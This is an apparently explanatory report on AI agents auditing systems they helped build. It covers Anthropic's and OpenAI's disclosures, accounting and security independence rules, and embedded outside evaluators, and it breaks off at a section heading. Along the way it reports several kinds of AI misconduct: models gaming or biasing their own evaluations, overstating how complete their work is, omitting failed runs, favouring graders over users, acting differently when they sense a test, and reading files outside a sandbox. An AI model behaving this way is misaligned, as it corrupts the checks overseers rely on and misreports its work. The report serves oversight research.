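# AI Agents That Audit the AI Systems They Help Build

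## How AI agents came to check systems they help build

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps. It opens files, edits code, runs programs, reads the output and picks its next action, with little human direction. Companies that develop AI now use agents for much of their own engineering. An agent may rewrite the program that feeds text to a model in training, find the fault that stopped a training run overnight, or produce practice problems for the next model. Any agent that has contributed code, data or design to a system is a builder agent of that system.

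AI developers also have to find out whether their systems are safe and meet both government rules and the developers' own. A check is any test or review meant to show this, and an audit is a set of checks that ends in a stated opinion. Most checks on a language model are programs that give the model thousands of questions or tasks, collect its answers and add up the scores. A company whose agents write most of its code has little reason to exclude its testing code, and an agent that can repair a test can also read the results. An auditor agent is an agent that runs a check, interprets the result, or both. The difficulty arises when the auditor agent is also a builder agent of the system it checks, or a copy or close relative of one.

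### How much of the building agents do

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that Claude produces a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Merged code is code the company has accepted into the shared store of programs it runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code.

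In August, Anthropic judged that AI help made its research significantly faster, though less than twice as fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then published an outside estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after its staff spent 11 weeks on internal data, surveys and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully retrace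 METR's reasoning.

Anthropic's engineers still choose the work, review the changes that agents generate and decide what to merge, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026). But they have far more code to review. By the second quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic developer was producing eight times as much code as before coding agents arrived, The Decoder reported. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and the median estimate among 130 employees in March was a fourfold gain. Reviewers have to read the extra code whether or not it makes developers more productive. If their hours for review stay the same, they can spend only an eighth as long on each line unless an agent does some of the reading.

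### The steps of a check

In a hypothetical example, a developer is about to train a model on text from the web and wants to remove pages that would help someone grow a dangerous pathogen. An agent writes the filter, and the developer asks the same agent to test it. The agent reports that the filter works. Filtering training data is ordinary practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that describes the model and the tests behind its release, lists classification among the methods used to clean and filter the model's training data.

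There are six steps between the request for a test and the report of success, and a builder agent could bias each one, by mistake or on purpose.

An agent choosing tests for a filter it built may test only English web pages about known pathogens, because it designed the filter around such pages. It would then leave out Russian forum posts and scanned laboratory notes. An agent that wanted to get the filter approved could leave out the same material deliberately, and the test plan would look the same. Developers leave similar gaps without any agent's help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that the company's automated behavioural audit, its main set of simulated situations for spotting misconduct, had thin coverage of scenarios with several agents and of very long tasks.

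Next the agent writes the test. It collects 500 dangerous pages by searching for the technical terms on which the filter itself relies, and the filter catches 490 of them, or 98%. Suppose that only half of the dangerous pages on the real web use those terms, and that the filter catches one in five of the rest. Its true catch rate is then

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 20% = 59%,

and about two dangerous pages in five pass into the training data. The agent has made a single mistake, an incomplete list of terms, but has made it in two places, and the copy in the test conceals the copy in the filter. Deliberate bias could take a cruder form, such as test code that records a pass whenever the program crashes.

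The settings used to run a test can change the score considerably. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 55.1% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line jobs, at its low effort setting and 65.4% at its highest. Settings can also change without the tester noticing. Gray Swan, a security company that attacks models to find their weaknesses, discovered that it had labelled some runs for earlier Claude system cards "without thinking" when a changed default had allowed the models to reason before acting. In the constructed case, the agent might test the filter on tidied text although the training pipeline will feed it raw web pages. It might also run the test several times and keep the best result.

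Grading turns outputs into scores. To grade the filter, somebody must decide whether each page was dangerous, and an agent doing this can call a borderline page harmless after the filter has let it through. Models already do much of this grading. In CoBench, an internal Anthropic test described in the Fable 5.1 card, a model diagnoses a fault that the company's engineers once solved, and a model grades the diagnosis against a rubric based on the cause the engineers identified. Some experiments suggest that models grade their own output generously, which would bias the scores.

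Someone then has to interpret the score, for example by deciding whether ten missed pages in 500 are bad luck or have something in common. This step leaves the most room for judgment, for people as much as for agents. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse on CoBench than the older Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic suggested that the result might be an artifact of the test, since staff found the newer model somewhat more useful for the same kind of work. That may well be right, but a builder with a stake in the result could have offered the same explanation. In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for risks from automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected and pointed to METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9.

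The agent's last step is to report the results. It can describe the same test as "the filter works" or as "the filter caught 98% of the English pages that contained its own search terms", and it might choose the shorter version without intending to deceive. When Anthropic's staff looked at how Mythos 5.1 fell short of human researchers in daily use, they found that it often presented guesses as facts, overstated how complete its work was and left important claims unverified. An agent that did intend to deceive could omit the runs that failed.

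An error in an early step affects all the later ones. The agent's method of collecting the 500 pages was flawed, so even a careful outsider who regrades them will confirm the 98% figure. So it matters which steps an independent auditor repeats, as well as who the auditor is.

### How closely the auditor is related to the builder

The developer in the example could have given the test to a different agent. How much that agent differs can vary, and it helps to distinguish four arrangements.

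In the simplest arrangement, the agent tests the filter in the same conversation in which it wrote it. A language model works from its context, the text available to it at each step. Everything that shaped the filter can therefore also shape the test, because the context now includes the developer's wish for a filter by Friday, the agent's reasons for its design and its statement that the job is done.

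The developer can instead paste the code into a new conversation with the same model. A language model remembers nothing from other conversations unless someone supplies a record, so the new copy has no sign that it is looking at its own work. But it has the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. If the builder left a slang term for a pathogen off the list because it learned nothing about the term in training, the copy will probably miss it too.

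Another model in the same family has its own weights, but its developer probably trained it on much of the same data and by similar methods. Product names don't reliably show whether two models have different weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so a developer who had one audit the other would be using the same weights for both roles while believing the auditor was a different model. A single product can also use more than one model. Safety classifiers on Fable 5.1 pass some requests about biology to Claude Opus 5, so a developer who asked Fable 5.1 to audit the pathogen filter might receive part of the audit from Opus 5.

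An auditing model from another developer has the least in common with the builder. It has still learned from much of the same public web, and it may run the same testing tools on the same rented computers. One model's output can also become another's training data. Anthropic trained Fable 5.1 partly on synthetic data generated by other models, so a model can help build a system without writing any of its code.

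All four arrangements describe how separate the auditor is from the builder. The auditor may also be related to the system it examines. A filter is an ordinary program, so no agent is a copy of it, but when an audit examines a language model, the same model can be the builder, the auditor and the system being checked.

### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude Opus 4.6

Something close to this happened in early 2026. Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 card, under the heading "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", that its evaluation process relied more and more on its own models. Working under time pressure, staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems. Of the six steps, the model helped with running the tests and interpreting them, and repairs to test code can easily change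 what a test measures.

Anthropic identified a risk that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could influence the infrastructure used to measure its capabilities. Such a model might benefit from a low score. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model crossed a threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to set out the risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Opus 4.6 came close enough to the threshold that benchmark tasks could no longer settle whether it had crossed it. Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on staff impressions of the model in long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed the model could fully replace such a researcher with the tooling then available or expected soon.

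Anthropic thought the risk insignificant in this case because it considered models trained under its current practices unlikely to have dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. Whether those reasons hold depends on what is known about deliberate falsification, and the second relies on the kind of tests the model had helped repair. Both reasons concern the model's goals, so neither addresses honest error. The passage ends with a warning that does apply to honest error. As models improve and schedules stay tight, Anthropic wrote, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand", or rely on a model for tasks that affect the integrity of an evaluation. The company said it was monitoring this risk and developing mitigations.

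The process did include human review. Specialist teams wrote up the model's capabilities, the separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised their report, and the chief executive and a designated officer made the decision. Outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, ran their own tests. But the internal reviewers worked from results that had come through the infrastructure in question.

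Later cards describe heavier use of models in checking and give this admission less prominence. The Fable 5.1 card, of September 2026, has no section heading like the one in February. Its alignment assessment, which looks for misconduct by the model, drew on tens of thousands of generated test transcripts. Experts read hundreds of transcripts themselves, supplemented by "extensive model-assisted review". The assessment also includes a section for Claude's own review of it. Claude also commented on the August Risk Report and disclosed that the decision to raise the stated level of risk had been contested inside the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

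In the September card, Anthropic acknowledged that outside evaluators, not its own evaluations, had caught the recent incidents. These included models' misconduct during cybersecurity tests and a case in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. The company has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. The incidents show that extensive internal checking can still miss problems that outside evaluators find. They do not show that model involvement caused the misses, since evaluations designed entirely by people also have blind spots.

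The newest card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, dates from November 2026. The model had already done engineering work at Anthropic before its release. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic credits it with helping to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Models also took part in the checking. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity goes through each audit transcript, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge found that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and had let this shape a real choice. cheema complains that the card's wording leaves the true prevalence unclear, and that Anthropic gives little idea of how such awareness changes the model's behaviour.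 Mowshowitz's section-by-section review of the new card has a heading on self-serving bias but none on the February disclosure that Claude had helped repair its own evaluations. He concentrates on what is new, however, so he could have passed over an admission carried over from an earlier card.

Developers and their critics can draw three rules from this situation. The strictest is that an auditor must have had no part in building the system it audits, which excludes the builder agent and, on most readings, its copies. The most permissive is that agents may check the systems they help build, as long as the checks find faults and people can inspect the work. An intermediate proposal is to treat independence as a matter of degree, measure how much the auditor and builder have in common, and require more independence where a wrong answer would do more harm.

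## The case for an auditor who took no part in the building

People who rely on an audit rarely see how the auditor reached a judgment. Investors reading a company's accounts cannot tell whether the auditor studied a doubtful entry or accepted it without checking, but they can find out whether the auditor's firm helped prepare the accounts. Independence rules in accounting and computer security therefore deal mostly with what auditors have done and who employs them, which outsiders can verify. The same reasoning supports the strictest rule for AI agents, which bars them from auditing any system they helped build. A developer testing its pathogen filter would have to use an agent that wrote none of the filter, and anyone with a reliable record of who did what could confirm that the developer had complied.

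### The self-review threat in accounting

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) publishes a code of ethics that many national codes for accountants follow. The IESBA code lists five kinds of threat to an accountant's judgment: self-interest, self-review, advocacy for a client, familiarity and intimidation. A self-review threat arises when accountants must rely on earlier work or judgments, either their own or those of others in their firm, and may fail to evaluate them properly. A firm faces this threat when it installs a client's financial software and then reports on whether the software works.

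Because the definition covers colleagues, a client cannot remove the threat by asking for a different partner from the same firm. Accountants also distinguish self-review from self-interest, although one event can involve both. *Objectivity of Engagement Quality Reviewer and Other Appropriate Reviewers*, a pronouncement on people who review other accountants' work, lists an accountant's discovery of a significant error in their own firm's earlier work as a self-interest threat. Reporting the error could lose the firm money and damage its reputation. Self-review would remain a danger even if reporting did the firm no harm, because the assumption that produced the error may also keep the reviewer from noticing it.

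Accountants who identify a threat can remove its cause, turn down the work or apply safeguards, such as having an uninvolved colleague review the work. ICAEW's *Code of Ethics*, the version for chartered accountants in England and Wales, defines safeguards as actions that "effectively reduce threats to an acceptable level". However, IESBA has ruled out safeguards against self-review for listed companies and other public-interest clients since December 2022. A firm that audits such a client may not sell it any service that might create a self-review threat to the audit.

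The United States had already moved far in this direction after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other services. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars a firm that audits a public company from keeping its books, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets, doing its actuarial work or running its internal audit, among other things. Congress wanted to stop audit firms from consulting for their clients, but Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi call the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) implementing rules less definitive than the Act. Under those rules, a firm may still perform several of the banned services if it can reasonably conclude that it will not audit the results. Tax work is not on the banned list, and according to the Journal of Accountancy,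 auditors may do it if the client's audit committee approves.

These exceptions would matter for agents. By the SEC's logic, an agent that wrote Anthropic's expenses software could still audit the company's biology filters, because it would not be judging its own work. Someone would also have to decide what counts as building. An agent that suggested one correction during a code review, or wrote a few hundred of the practice problems used in training, would be a hard case.

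Economists have not established that the ban made audits better. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no significant link, among financially distressed companies, between what a company paid its auditor for other services and whether the auditor warned that the company might fail. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that companies buying more of these services were more likely to just meet or beat earnings forecasts, which can be a sign of manipulated accounts. In both studies, companies chose how much to buy, so neither isolates the effect of the purchases.

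### Separation of duties in computer security

Security specialists arrived at a similar rule while trying to prevent fraud. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), Clark and Wilson observed that armed forces mainly wanted computers to keep secrets, while businesses mainly wanted to keep their records correct. Businesses had protected paper records by dividing each sensitive task among several people. One employee orders goods, another records their arrival and a third approves payment, so an employee would need an accomplice to pay a supplier that does not exist. Clark and Wilson's model applies the same division to software. Staff may change important data only through certified programs, and anyone who can write or certify such a program may not run it on live data.

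That rule is narrower than the one under discussion for agents. It keeps programmers from operating their own programs, but lets the same person write a program and certify it. Other security rules separate more duties. NIST, the US standards institute, includes separation of duties as control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), its catalogue for federal computer systems. An organisation must identify and document the duties that different people have to perform, and set access permissions to match. NIST adds that staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions.

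Permissions work almost the same way for agents as for people. An agent without write access to the test results cannot alter them, whatever its motives, even if it is a copy of the builder. A developer could let its filter-writing agent read a general description of the test set, hide the 500 test pages from it and have a separate program record the score.

The protection against accomplices transfers less well to AI agents. Clark and Wilson acknowledged that separation fails when employees collude, and suggested choosing people for each task at random so that no one could count on a friendly partner. Employees who plan a fraud together have to find each other and risk exposure, but two copies of one model can make the same mistake, or act on the same unwanted goal, without communicating. Choosing the copies at random would not help, because they are all the same model. An organisation could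 therefore assign building and approval to two separate accounts, run one model behind both, and comply with AC-5 in form only.

### Evidence from human auditors

The best experimental evidence on auditor independence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a study of factories in Gujarat, India, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues. The state required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year trial with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a changed audit system.

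Under that system, the plants were randomly assigned auditors instead of choosing them. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent technicians visited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the technicians' readings.

Auditors under the old arrangement reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by faulty instruments. Auditors under the changed system were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. In response, the plants cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

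The trial shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed. It introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurement together and added the accuracy bonus a year later, so a regulator that copied only the payment rule could not count on the same result. The trial tested auditors' dependence on the client. Because the auditors had not built the factories, it provides little evidence about how well people judge their own work. For AI developers, the repeat measurements are probably the most useful part, since they can expose a false report whether the auditor was bribed, careless or loyal. In the constructed example, the developer could send a random sample of the filter's test pages to an outside biologist.

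The Gujarat auditors probably knew that many of their figures were false. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) focuses more on auditors who believe they are being fair. It draws on psychological research showing that people readily accept evidence for a conclusion they want and search harder for flaws in evidence against it. An auditor who wants to keep a client may resolve one doubtful item in the client's favour, then use that decision as the starting point for the next, and each step will seem reasonable to the auditor. If this account is right, fines and ethics training will do little, because the auditors don't think they are doing anything wrong. The remedy has to be structural, such as taking away the client's power to hire and fire the auditor.

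Their paper reviews research and develops a theory rather than reporting a new experiment, but Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore had described a relevant experiment in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). They gave 139 auditors at a large US accounting firm five ambiguous cases. Half the auditors imagined that the company under review had hired them, and half imagined that they worked for another company doing business with it. The first group was on average 30% more likely to conclude that the company's accounts followed the rules, even though nobody's pay depended on the answer. Participants may have acted the part they thought the researchers expected, which weakens the evidence. The result still suggests that agents might be biased in a similar way, since they also learn whose side they are on from a few lines of instructions.

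### How far the argument carries over to agents

An agent has no fee to lose, no prospect of a job with the client and no colleagues to disappoint, but the commercial interests of the company that runs it can still bias its audits of its own work. The company's employees write the agent's instructions. If a manager who wants to release a model on Friday asks an agent to "confirm that the filter works", that wording can influence the result even if the agent has no ambitions of its own.

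Training rewards are the closest counterpart to fees. Developers train models partly by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, so a model often rewarded for passing tests may tend to make tests pass. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, describes earlier joint work with OpenAI in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In that work, models increasingly favoured what their grader preferred over what users asked for as this kind of training went on. Unlike a fee, which gives one auditor a reason to please one client, a tendency learned in training is present in every copy of the model on every job. Rewards could also create the opposite problem, because a model rewarded for finding faults could learn to report faults that are not there.

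Human auditors also defend what they have said before, and an agent may do the same while its own claims of success are in its context. Starting a new conversation removes those claims. Accountants observe a cooling-off period of a year or more before auditing a former employer, but they still remember the work afterwards. If commitment to earlier work were the whole problem, there would be no good reason for the strict rule to exclude fresh copies of the builder.

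The case for excluding copies of a model has to rest on their shared weights. Copies share no profits, but a fresh copy has the same gaps in knowledge as the one that did the work, even though it has no memory of that work. Partners in an accounting firm share profits and a reputation, which is one reason the code counts a colleague's work as one's own. But their training and experience differ, so a new partner may know something the first does not, while having the same loyalty to the firm.

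Punishment is harder to carry over from human auditors to AI agents. Andersen lost its business, and accountants who approve false accounts can lose their licences or go to prison. Nobody can fine an agent, and though a developer can retrain or withdraw one, that may not deter its successor. Penalties therefore have to fall on the company, or on an employee who has agreed to answer for the result.

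A strict rule would also exclude far more agents than its supporters may intend. If "no part in the building" applied to the whole model family, hardly any Claude model could audit anything important at Anthropic, since Claude writes most of the code there. Anthropic could use human auditors instead, if they had the time. It could also use a competitor's model, but would have to show the competitor its confidential code unless the model's weights were public and Anthropic could run it on its own computers. A rule that excluded only models with the builder's exact weights would be easier to follow, but would allow a related model trained on much of the same data. Accountants faced a similar choice when they decided how far a "firm" extends, and their code now covers networks of associated firms.

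### What the law and professional standards require

The European Union's AI Act puts stricter duties on high-risk systems, such as programs that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness, but it lets many providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, check their own compliance. Under Article 43, the provider carries out an internal assessment for most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Biometric systems are the main exception. Their provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied the relevant European standards or common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. AI that forms part of a medical device, a machine or certain other products goes through the existing procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body.

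Amendments in 2026 delayed these duties. The high-risk rules now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. General-purpose models such as Claude come under separate provisions. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful ones to evaluate them and document the tests, but does not itself require an outside auditor.

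Where a notified body takes part, Article 31 comes close to the strict rule. The body must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors. It may not take part in designing, developing, selling or using high-risk AI systems, or offer consultancy that would compromise its judgment. Yet a notified body could meet all these requirements and still use Claude to examine a system that Claude wrote. A provider doing its own internal assessment may also give the examination to the agent that wrote the code, as long as the company takes responsibility for the declaration.

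The same is true of ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for organisations that certify AI management systems, which are companies' procedures for developing and using AI. It builds on a general standard that bars a certification body from certifying a management system it advised on, and requires people who gave such advice to wait two years before auditing that client. These requirements separate consultants from certifiers, but they do not prevent a copy of a model from reviewing procedures the model wrote.

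UK and US regulators expect a named person to issue the opinion when auditors use generative AI, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026). This makes that person responsible and gives them a strong reason to be careful, but it does not help them detect a fault that both the builder and the auditing tool missed. The UK's Financial Reporting Council found in 2025 that the largest audit firms were not formally measuring how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

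Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that professional codes treat independence as a matter of people and money, and as something an auditor either has or lacks. They would instead grade independence by degree, with shared models as one of the factors. They find a similar gap in a 2026 UK government toolkit for public-sector AI, which calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but doesn't specify how independent they must be. A civil servant could follow it by sending the code to a colleague outside the team, who pastes it into the same model that helped write it.

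### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, began letting outsiders into their offices in the second half of 2026. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues had made the main argument for doing so that January, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They wanted outside auditors with access to confidential information to verify developers' safety claims, and thought the public was right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". To keep auditors independent, they proposed disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors. They also called for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, which is roughly the approach tested in the Gujarat trial.

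In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team such access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Its conditions for evaluators include expertise in how tests of AI can go wrong and independence, which for Anthropic rules out holding its shares or depending on it financially. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the METR team had six people and that Anthropic could not veto their publications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company supplied equipment and workspace and kept the right to require redactions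 of certain sensitive findings.

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own threshold for an early warning. A developer might be lenient in judging whether it has crossed a threshold, since crossing one creates work and delay. METR could publish its view because its terms protect its right to share high-level conclusions better than its right to share evidence. For its companion study of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, METR had the right to reveal that the company had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them.

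Readers still cannot examine the redacted evidence. Anthropic wants to keep it from other AI developers, whose work it could accelerate, but on 4 December, Byrne (2026) wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company had declined to give the unredacted report to the House of Commons committee he chairs. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. An accounting firm's regulator can inspect its unpublished working papers, but METR has no regulator that could read its evidence on the public's behalf. Brundage and colleagues recommend creating an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms.

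OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their jobs and terms differ a good deal.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publication terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning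 run and will set its own priorities within the agreed access.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab takes no payment beyond computing costs and facilities. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff members and decides on each request for further access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so the public will have to trust that committee to act on any findings about internal models.

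Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, has an arrangement closer to consulting. Its assessment covers monitoring and debugging training runs, and is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help. An accountant would see a self-review threat if Goodfire later gave a public opinion on a model whose training it had helped to debug. The work may well make the model safer, but a different organisation should audit the model.

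### Disputes over the evaluators' independence

Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. For example, the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. A checklist covers whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

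Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these conditions miss conflicts that scientific journals have long required authors to declare. The employment question covers only jobs held at the same time, so someone who left the developer last month, recently finished a consulting contract or has a job offer from the company can answer "no". PNAS, by comparison, asks about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites METR's disclosures about its assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR correctly entered "no" for simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the discussions candidly, but in its notes on the process rather than in the checklist answer.

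Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a competitor of the assessed company from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it but could continue the assessment. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire, so this is more a weakness in the rule than evidence of a biased assessment. The EU's AI Act is stricter and requires notified bodies to be independent of competitors as well. Bak-Coleman adds that no disclosure form can deal with an evaluator's hope that the company will invite it back.

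Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR would fail the test accountants apply. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models, and Gyges considers these valuable. He also objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. His suspicion that the arrangement is meant to obstruct real oversight goes beyond this evidence, and METR's published disagreement over the threshold counts somewhat against it. But his objection about authority holds regardless of anyone's motives, because a developer that can dismiss its auditor has some of the power that the Gujarat plants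 had over theirs.

Working inside a company may also create the loyalties that independence rules try to avoid. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who join Friday staff drinks find criticism harder because the employees almost become friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the plan a recipe for "cultural capture". Even if the auditor were an AI, the people who choose its questions and write up its results would still socialize with the staff.

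### What outsiders lack

Chiodo does not conclude that auditors should stay outside. In his experience, they need people even more than documents, because an auditor with a million files and nobody to explain them can get nothing done. Barring anyone who helped build a system from auditing it therefore has a drawback, since the people and agents that built it usually know the most about it. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration acknowledged that companies assessing themselves have better access to relevant material, and judged internal evaluation more mature than external evaluation. It still thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, partly because companies may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be.

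When an auditor first sees a model can matter as much as what the auditor knows. Outside evaluators have often received models only when they were nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may already be doing harm inside the company by the time an outsider first sees it. Apollo sells evaluations and would gain from wider access, but that does not affect its point about timing.

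The access OpenAI offers assessors still falls short of what its employees have, although Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to reporters that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's terms require its staff to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

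Audit staff are also scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because a role that nobody on the audit team understands will go unexamined. Current teams are tiny by that measure. METR's eleven-week assessment of research at Anthropic used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, compared with thousands of employees at Anthropic.

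Even a large and well-informed team of auditors would lack an agreed measure of safety. The technicians in Gujarat could put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, and accountants can compare a company's books with accounting rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI developers do not make standard claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor with no stake in the answer could therefore give an independent opinion but would have little to check it against. The lack of a measure weakens self-assessment at least as much, because a vague standard gives a builder more room to interpret a result in its own favour, and others cannot expose this by repeating the measurement.

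Outsiders who are short of staff will use agents too. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free tokens for its assessment and that METR used them mostly to analyse data. The tokens were for Claude, so part of the outside analysis of how much Claude accelerates Anthropic's research probably ran on Claude. METR's people took no money from Anthropic and had built none of its systems, so on those two points they would have met most professional tests of independence. An evaluator who applied the strict rule to the analysis as well would need to bring another developer's model into the host's offices or do the work by hand. Transluce has permission to use some of its own tools at OpenAI, but broader access will depend on OpenAI's consent.

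## The case for letting AI agents check their own systems

The strict rule would sometimes require an evaluator to work without agents and leave most of the evidence unread. The permissive rule avoids this by letting agents audit systems they helped build. Its supporters can add that a builder agent already has information an outsider would need weeks to collect, and that checking improves as models do. Some evidence supports each argument, but most of it comes from models that check users' behaviour or other agents' logs, and only a little from agents that check their own engineering.

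### More text than people can read

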